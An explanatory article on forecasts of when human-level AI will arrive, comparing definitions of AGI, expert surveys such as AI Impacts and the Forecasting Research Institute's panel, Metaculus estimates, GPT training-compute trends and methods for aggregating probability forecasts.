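# Forecasts of Human-Level AI and of How Far GPT-4's Successors Would Surpass It

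## What a forecast of human-level AI says

Human-level AI is a loose term for AI that matches people at most or all tasks. AI researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and members of the public have all predicted when it will arrive, with dates ranging from the next few years into the next century.

In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4, and many people began to link the arrival of human-level AI to a second prediction, whether the next model in the series would again be far more capable. Someone who expects a large jump with every generation has reason to expect human-level AI soon, and a weak successor would be evidence for a later date. But a model can be far more capable than GPT-4 and still fall well short of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on a scale where 100% is artificial general intelligence (AGI),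 the most common name for human-level AI. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%, with the largest remaining gap in long-term memory.

### Reading a probability forecast

Careful forecasters spread probability over many years rather than naming one. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. Her median forecast, the date by which she thinks it as likely as not to have arrived, is 2040, and people usually quote this number. It leaves out the 10% chance she gives to arrival within about four years, which a government might want to prepare for, and the 10% chance she gives to human-level AI not arriving by 2080. Another forecaster could share her median but give 1% by 2030 and 99% by 2050, and so disagree with her about how likely a much earlier or later arrival is. Arrival in 2033 would not prove the first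 forecaster wrong, because she put a 40% chance on arrival between 2030 and 2040.

Her lopsided curve, with ten years between the first two dates and forty between the last two, is typical of real forecasts. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, includes Eli Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding. He puts the chance at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the median he got from the group's model but widened the curve at both ends, a change that the median alone doesn't show.

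Some published median dates also apply only if AGI arrives. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In its spring 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so 2050 is not the experts' overall median date. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%, which would be reached somewhere in the late 2050s, since the experts' conditional 75% date is 2065. Both estimates are rough, because medians from two separate questions do not multiply exactly.

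For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asked others how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Its "50% by" date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports the middle expert's answer. These methods can give different dates even when the experts surveyed hold the same opinions.

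### What counts as human-level

AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody can check a claim to have built it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra*.

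Forecasters need a firmer definition, and each group has written its own. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, uses a list of four tests. In December 2026, three months after Brockman's remark, its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open, with an estimate of April 2030. The main definitions compare as follows.

| Milestone | What the system must do | Physical work? | Limit on cost |
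|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, unaided, better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than the workers |
| Full automation of labour, FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than the workers |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | In each mainly non-physical occupation, beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks | No | At most five times the human cost |
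| General AI system (Metaculus) | Pass a long conversation test, a knowledge test and a programming test, and assemble a model car | One task | None |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project | No | 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | Replace the human researchers too, with judgement equal to the best of them | No | A further 1% for the research work |
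| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation | No | Any tenth of those jobs at once, on half the country's AI computing power |

The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, even though the two look almost identical. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

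The Metaculus tests are the most concrete. In the conversation test, judges spend two hours trying to identify the machine by asking questions that favour human participants. In the car test, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari from written instructions. The other two tests use published question sets, one on academic and professional subjects and one on programming problems like those employers set in interviews. But the wording has shifted. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market's copy of the question, still requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test as well as a 90% average. A March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, mentions only the average. Under Manifold's wording, a credible statement by the developers can also settle the question without a public demonstration.

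The AI Futures Project instead chose its milestones to track the ability to do AI research first, because an AI with that ability might speed up the arrival of everything else. In August 2026, the group described its Automated Coder milestone more plainly, as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. A system that reaches this milestone might have no knowledge of medicine or law.

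The definitions can classify the same program differently. Suppose a program does any desk job better than 90% of the professionals who hold it, is available for anyone to buy, and costs twice as much to run as the person it replaces. It meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, although the question also requires a majority of the panel to agree. It is not HLMI, because it costs more than a worker and cannot do physical work such as bricklaying. It would not resolve the Metaculus question either, because it cannot physically build the car. 80,000 Hours criticises the Metaculus definition as potentially both too strict and too loose. The robotics test may delay the date until after AI can do most remote work, yet a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to carry out a long project or produce a new scientific idea.

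The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the answers that superforecasters gave in and after a 2022 tournament. For a system that passes four tests much like those of Metaculus (with a video game in place of the car), their median was 2060. They gave a 13% chance that AI cheap enough to substitute fully for human labour, or to transform the world as deeply, would exist by 2070. They gave only a 3.8% chance that world output in some year by 2070 would exceed its previous peak by 15%, which is one way to define "transformative" AI. About 33 people answered the first question, while 78 answered the other two in a follow-up survey without prizes for accuracy, so part of the gap may come from who answered and how, though it is hard to believe that all of it does.

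Unlike the other questions, the one about world output depends on people putting AI to use. AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could do a pharmacist's work would count towards HLMI as soon as someone could build it, even if the law reserved the job for humans for another thirty years. For narrower tasks in the same survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is slightly closer to adoption because it requires the system to be on sale. So a forecast of HLMI by 2047 is not a forecast of mass unemployment by then, and slow uptake of AI in offices is weak evidence against the forecast.

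### Measuring GPT-4's successors

"Far more capable than GPT-4" also needs a defined measure, because some predictions refer to what goes into a model and others to what it can do.

The usual measure of input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts only the final training run and leaves out the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but that OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5's development as a whole.

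Most of that compute used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The balance began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer who spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training gets the performance that once required $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Since then, the size of a training run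 has been a much poorer guide to how good the model is.

Output is harder to measure. Developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to compare models. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate a good model from a much better one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so any later model can gain at most two points. Comparing models across several generations therefore requires either a series of increasingly hard tests or a measure with no maximum.

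The main GPT models, with their release dates and what outsiders know or estimate about their training compute, are these:

| Model | Release | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | Below 10²³ FLOP (estimate) |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About 10²¹ FLOP (estimate) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (estimate) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No figure; probably more than GPT-5 |
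| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure; probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No figure; OpenAI's largest run, on over 100,000 GPUs |

The limit for the first GPT and the threshold for GPT-4 both come from Epoch AI. *GPT-4 Predictions* takes the GPT-3 figure from Epoch AI's data. The GPT-2 figure follows from a comparison in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, which says that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would equal a million repeats of GPT-2's training.

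Before GPT-5, each whole-number generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. The increases varied (GPT-3 to GPT-4 was at least thirtyfold on these figures), but they were regular enough for people to extrapolate to about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. OpenAI instead trained a smaller model and relied on post-training. Its shortage of machines did not last long. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month.

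The term "GPT-4's successor" is ambiguous. Epoch AI believes that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A string of smaller updates followed GPT-5, beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, according to 9to5Mac. A prediction about "the next generation" can therefore be tested only if it specifies a model, a date or an amount of compute.

### What each kind of evidence can observe

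Nobody can observe human-level AI in advance, so every forecasting method relies on indirect evidence. Surveys collect the opinions of AI researchers, who understand the technology, but 80,000 Hours notes that forecasting is a separate skill and that publishing papers on one type of algorithm does little to develop it. Forecasting panels and prediction platforms draw on people who have that skill, at least for political and economic events in the near future. It is unknown whether the skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Company leaders can see models that nobody outside has used, but their need to raise money may bias their forecasts.

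Other methods start from measurements of AI itself. In scaling experiments, researchers train models of different sizes and record how the error in predicting text falls as compute grows, but they cannot tell from this error alone what work a model can do. Trends in benchmark results are a more direct measure of that, though only for the kinds of task that someone has turned into a test. Forecasts based on these trends also assume that the trends will continue. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far, and says it would not confidently extend its own preferred trend for thirty years.

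Models that derive a date from computing power start with chips and spending, which analysts can count, but also depend on an assumption about how much compute human-level AI requires. Models of automated AI research depend on more assumptions. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the numbers in its own model are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The group also made a very simple extrapolation from the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

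We can compare past forecasts with the models that followed GPT-4, but most predictions old enough to check concern single tasks or the next few years of progress. A forecaster can do well on those and still be wrong by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

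## Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, and a little under a third replied, 170 people in all. It asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers gave a 50% chance of this by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Some of the groups came from conferences on general AI and the philosophy of AI, whose participants had presumably taken the idea more seriously than most researchers had.

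AI Impacts has since surveyed a broader population, people who publish at the leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. Its HLMI question also sets a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, which asked about most professions. Machines must be able to do every task both better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

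| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys. The wider choice of venues does not seem to explain the 13-year shift, since the added researchers held much the same opinions as the others. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

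Forecasts for specific tasks hardly changed. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. This is partly because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move. Even so, researchers revised their forecasts for human-level AI much more than their forecasts for the steps towards it. If they had recalculated carefully, both would probably have changed.

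A separate survey from late 2019 gives another reason to doubt that respondents pay close attention to wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the answers of machine-learning researchers, some of whom had also taken part in 2016. The survey used a looser definition than AI Impacts did, requiring machines to manage "every or almost every task" that humans can do, with no condition about cost. The 50% date was 2060, almost the same as for the stricter definition in 2016 and 2022.

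AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, before GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the 2047 date is probably later than the one researchers would have given by the end of 2024. Even the newer forecasts may have been too late on at least one question. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years.

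Newer surveys focus on what researchers want and fear. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers' attitudes to AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Support for a slowdown does not show when researchers expect human-level AI, since a researcher might want to slow down because she expects human-level AI within five years or because she dislikes what present systems already do.

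### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts calculates the 2047 date from three estimates by each respondent, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66.

A computer then draws a smooth curve as close as it can to the three points, which gives the respondent an implied probability for every other year as well. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, often with a long, slow tail. Two numbers fix the curve, a shape k and a scale θ. The chance of arrival within t years is

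F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The program picks the k and θ that give the smallest squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities. For each year it then takes the mean of everyone's probabilities:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

Suppose three people reply. Ana's dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance are 2, 15 and 50 years away. Ben's are 3, 20 and 66 years away, and Chloe's are 46, 300 and 997. These answers fit the simplest gamma curves (k = 1), which give the probability within t years as F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until the person's 50% date.

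| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 5% | 38% |
| 31 | 76% | 66% | 7% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 21% | 72% |
| 521 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% |

Ben is the median respondent, and his 50% date is 20 years away. The average curve does not reach 50% until year 31, because Chloe's very low probabilities lower it. A newspaper that reported the average curve would therefore give a date 11 years later than Ben's, even though two of the three people give HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years.

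Averaging probabilities limits the effect of one extreme answer. If Chloe changed her 50% date from 300 years to 3,000, the average curve would reach 50% in year 34 instead of year 31, while a plain average of the three dates would rise from 112 years to 1,012. Real respondents also give extreme answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw data from 2023 and found that the mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million years, while the median was 100.

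At the far end of the average curve, however, one respondent can determine the result. Once Ana and Ben are practically certain, the date when the average reaches 90% depends only on Chloe's answers, which delay it until year 521. Near the start of the real curves, a minority shifts the average in the opposite direction. Most respondents gave FAOL a very low probability by 2040 or 2060, but a minority gave it a high one, which lifts the average well above the typical answer. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%, so the average of around 50% describes a view that few respondents hold.

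### Tasks and occupations

Researchers put FAOL much later than HLMI in their raw answers, so the choice of average cannot explain the gap. Among researchers whom AI Impacts asked for a year, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70. Among those it asked for probabilities, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Different people answered the two questions (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), but AI Impacts assigned them at random and found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

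Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so the people who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. This would explain the whole gap only if they expected a disruption to hold science back for decades. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations and desk work when they thought about tasks. Their answers to another question count against this explanation, because when asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or in science (77), ahead of healthcare (56) and management (49).

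Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. A fourth explanation, the order of the questions, seems more convincing. Before giving a date for FAOL, researchers had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would hold out longer than most, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. "Every task" in the HLMI question includes the same hard cases, but the question doesn't prompt respondents to think of them.

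If that is right, the FAOL answers reflect more thought, which is a reason to take the later date seriously. They may also reflect a failure of imagination, since the job that researchers find hardest to picture a machine doing may not be the hardest to automate. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. Its answers are also inconsistent on a smaller scale. In 2023, the combined forecast was 27 years for solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, but 24 years for machines that can do every task, including mathematics.

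### Years and probabilities

Forecasts of HLMI depend on how the question is asked, which suggests that respondents do not have a settled forecast in mind. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents named years and half gave probabilities. The 50% date for HLMI was 2040 in the first group and 2057 in the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question produces more accurate answers.

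The same thing happens with much more concrete questions. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, her forecast would be the median in the group that gave probabilities. Adamczewski shows that it would be later than about 85% of the answers in the group that named years.

This problem affects comparisons between surveys less than it affects the dates themselves, provided the mixture of questions stays the same. Even the later of the two HLMI dates in 2023 was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined date in 2022. So researchers probably did come to expect HLMI sooner during that year, though it is unclear whether the new date was 2040 or 2057.

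Even among researchers who answered the same question, about the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Researchers do not seem fully aware of how much they disagree. Only 10% thought that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, and 44% thought "not much". Forecasts also varied by background, with researchers who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

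Readers of the published graphs can easily miss this disagreement. The narrow band around the average curve shows how precisely AI Impacts knows the average, not how much respondents agree, and it shrinks as more people reply. Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to hold 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the entire graph.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski proposes four changes to the analysis of the 2023 data and is much surer of some than of others. He is most confident that any summary should show the range of opinion, which he would do by shading the area that contains the middle half of the individual curves.

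He would also merge the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, weighting them equally, partly because readers remember one number and, given two, can pick the one that suits them. Of the 20 academic works he looked at that cited the 2023 results, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The public impression that AI researchers expect human-level AI around 2047 therefore depends a good deal on which question authors chose to cite.

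His third change is to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, this would reproduce Ben's curve. Adamczewski has very low confidence that this is an improvement, although it changes the numbers a great deal. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which many specialists recommend and which responds more strongly to extreme forecasts. If two people forecast 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean drops only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives 1.0%. The geometric method doesn't work on these data because many respondents' curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value can make the whole result 0% or 100%.

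The last change is to the fitted curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The resulting error is small for most respondents but serious for the worst 15% or so. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. To his surprise, the combined forecast hardly changed, so this flaw matters less than the choice of question or of average.

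| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% date for FAOL under the original method is slightly earlier than the published 2116.) Using the median removes the long tail, because the minority who think full automation is many centuries away no longer affect the 80% date. The merged forecast also suggests more certainty than either of the originals, with only 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates. This is misleading unless the range of opinion is shown beside it. A quarter of the individual curves put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

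The merged date is harder to justify than the range. If two wordings of nearly the same question produce answers decades apart, a date halfway between them need not be closer to the truth than either. Adamczewski grants that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but points out that AI Impacts already merges the answers of people who named years with those of people who gave probabilities. Anyone who objects to merging in principle would have to reject the 2047 date too. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than any single year. AI Impacts hosts his reanalysis on its site, and he says it plans to use his code for later surveys.

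### Who replies, and what they know

About one in five of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2016 replied, and about one in seven in 2023. If those who replied expect human-level AI sooner than those who didn't, the surveys' dates will be too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. After headlines about a 5% chance of human extinction, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. Either bias would make the dates earlier, because enthusiasts and alarmed researchers both tend to believe that powerful AI is close.

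Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that people underrate the method's robustness because of misunderstandings, and accepts that AI Impacts may be partly to blame because its write-up of the 2022 survey was terse. The design does answer some of the complaints, because AI Impacts deliberately varies the wording of its questions and assigns the versions at random, which revealed how much the wording affects the answers. In 2023, researchers from the old and new venues gave similar opinions, which is also mildly reassuring about the choice of conferences, but doesn't show whether the roughly six in seven who did not reply would have said the same.

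Even with a perfect response rate, AI researchers might not be good at forecasting AI, which is a separate skill from building it. Grace and colleagues add that researchers may not know enough about the non-technical factors that affect progress. Respondents also have limited experience to draw on when forecasting events decades away, as the HLMI question requires. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. When AI Impacts asked how much slower progress would have been with half the funding, computing or other inputs, so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect they misunderstood the question.

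Technical knowledge may still improve forecasts over short periods. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters, though they expected slower progress than occurred. The comparison used near-term benchmarks and revenue, which favours people who follow the field closely. It gives no direct evidence about who forecasts better as far ahead as the 2040s.

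### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a survey that people often cite as evidence for long timelines. The panel asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, about a sixth as many as AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

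An answer to the AAAI question does not imply a date for AGI. A researcher could believe that larger versions of existing models will never reach AGI, but that someone will find a new method that does within five years. Another could think that scaling will probably work, but will take until 2060 because enough chips and power stations will not exist sooner. The AAAI result is therefore compatible with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, or by a much earlier or later date.

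The meaning of an answer also depends on what the respondent counted as a current approach. In early 2025, reasoning models were only a few months old, and developers were starting to spend more on reinforcement learning. A respondent who took "scaling up" to mean more pretraining on more text could consistently answer "very unlikely" and expect rapid progress by other means. The same answer was a much stronger claim if the respondent included reinforcement learning and every other method then in use, because it then depended on whether these methods share a limitation.

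## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and named individuals

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at certain conferences, so a change in the average date they predict does not show that any one researcher has changed her mind. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people month after month. It chose about 340 experts for their standing in their fields: 119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia) and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

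The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the panel's aim as finding out what these groups believe about AI and why. Panelists give numbers and explain them. Events will settle most of the questions, so the institute can later see whose forecasts were best. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated questioning may also help to separate real changes of mind from noise. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters from the panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Both groups' averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters.

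### LEAP's date for AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same 80% for superforecasters, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 gives the overall ones.

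| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The 2057 date assumes that the conditional chance rises steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, reaching 62.5% halfway between. For superforecasters, multiplying by 0.8 gives a 40% chance by 2047, but one median year is not enough to work out when they would reach 50%.

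The result is rough because the 80% and the 2050 may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 35% | 33% |
| Second | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 33% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, while the median of the panelists' overall chances is 33%. With other numbers, the product could be too low instead. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two estimates before taking the median.

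LEAP's date is also a forecast of opinion, because the question treats AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2045. Counting votes is much easier than proving that a system outperforms 90% of professionals in every desk job. But the institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2050.

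The institute's announcement also gives two descriptions of AGI, which could be met in different years. The question uses the 90th percentile of professionals and a limit on cost. A footnote describes a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost.

### A dispute over votes and probabilities

People can easily confuse a forecast of votes with a forecast of events, as an earlier LEAP question shows. In summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid progress.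 In November 2025 the institute published these numbers as probabilities, so experts appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be much higher than 55%.

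The same confusion can affect a careful panelist. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would vote for the rapid scenario if it happened, and 10% would if it didn't. The average share she expects is (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%. This is her best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises the square of the error. If LEAP penalised the size of the error, her best answer would be 10%, which she thinks is the most likely result. She would not answer 20% in either case, though that is the number readers of the report wanted.

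The institute accepted the criticism, and by early December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but the data remain flawed because some panelists probably answered the question as written while others gave their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster has said he made this mistake.

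Bouchard's first complaint was that offering the "slow" scenario as the minimum might lead panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Even in that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that panelists could choose "slow" as the best match for anything slower, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagree that much about what AI can do now, this may explain some of their disagreement about 2030.

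The 2026 question about AGI avoids the main fault because respondents estimate the probability that a majority will agree, though this is still a forecast of a vote.

### Metaculus

The Metaculus question about the first general AI system opened in August 2020, and about 1,900 people have made forecasts on it. To count as general, a system must be a single piece of software that passes all four tests described earlier. Manifold's copy of the question sets the pass mark for the programming test at 90%.

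The estimate has moved a long way in both directions.

| Date of estimate | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | | 80,000 Hours |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | 2033 | From 2029 | 80,000 Hours |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus |
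| About October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | | Metaculus |

The estimate for early 2025 is uncertain. In a podcast recorded in January 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) put it at July 2031 and said it had since moved to November 2033. With either figure for early 2025, the forecast date moved two to four years later during 2025, then about three and a half years earlier.

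The median is now the same as in early 2025, when forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026. No system has met the conditions, so a forecaster who had learnt nothing else would drop that 25% and take a new median from the remaining 75%. The new median would be the old 62.5% point, halfway between April 2030 and April 2038, which is April 2034. Forecasters who still say April 2030 must therefore have seen evidence of faster progress than they expected. The same effect probably explains part of the move to later dates during 2025, since each month without a general AI system ruled out some of the earliest dates.

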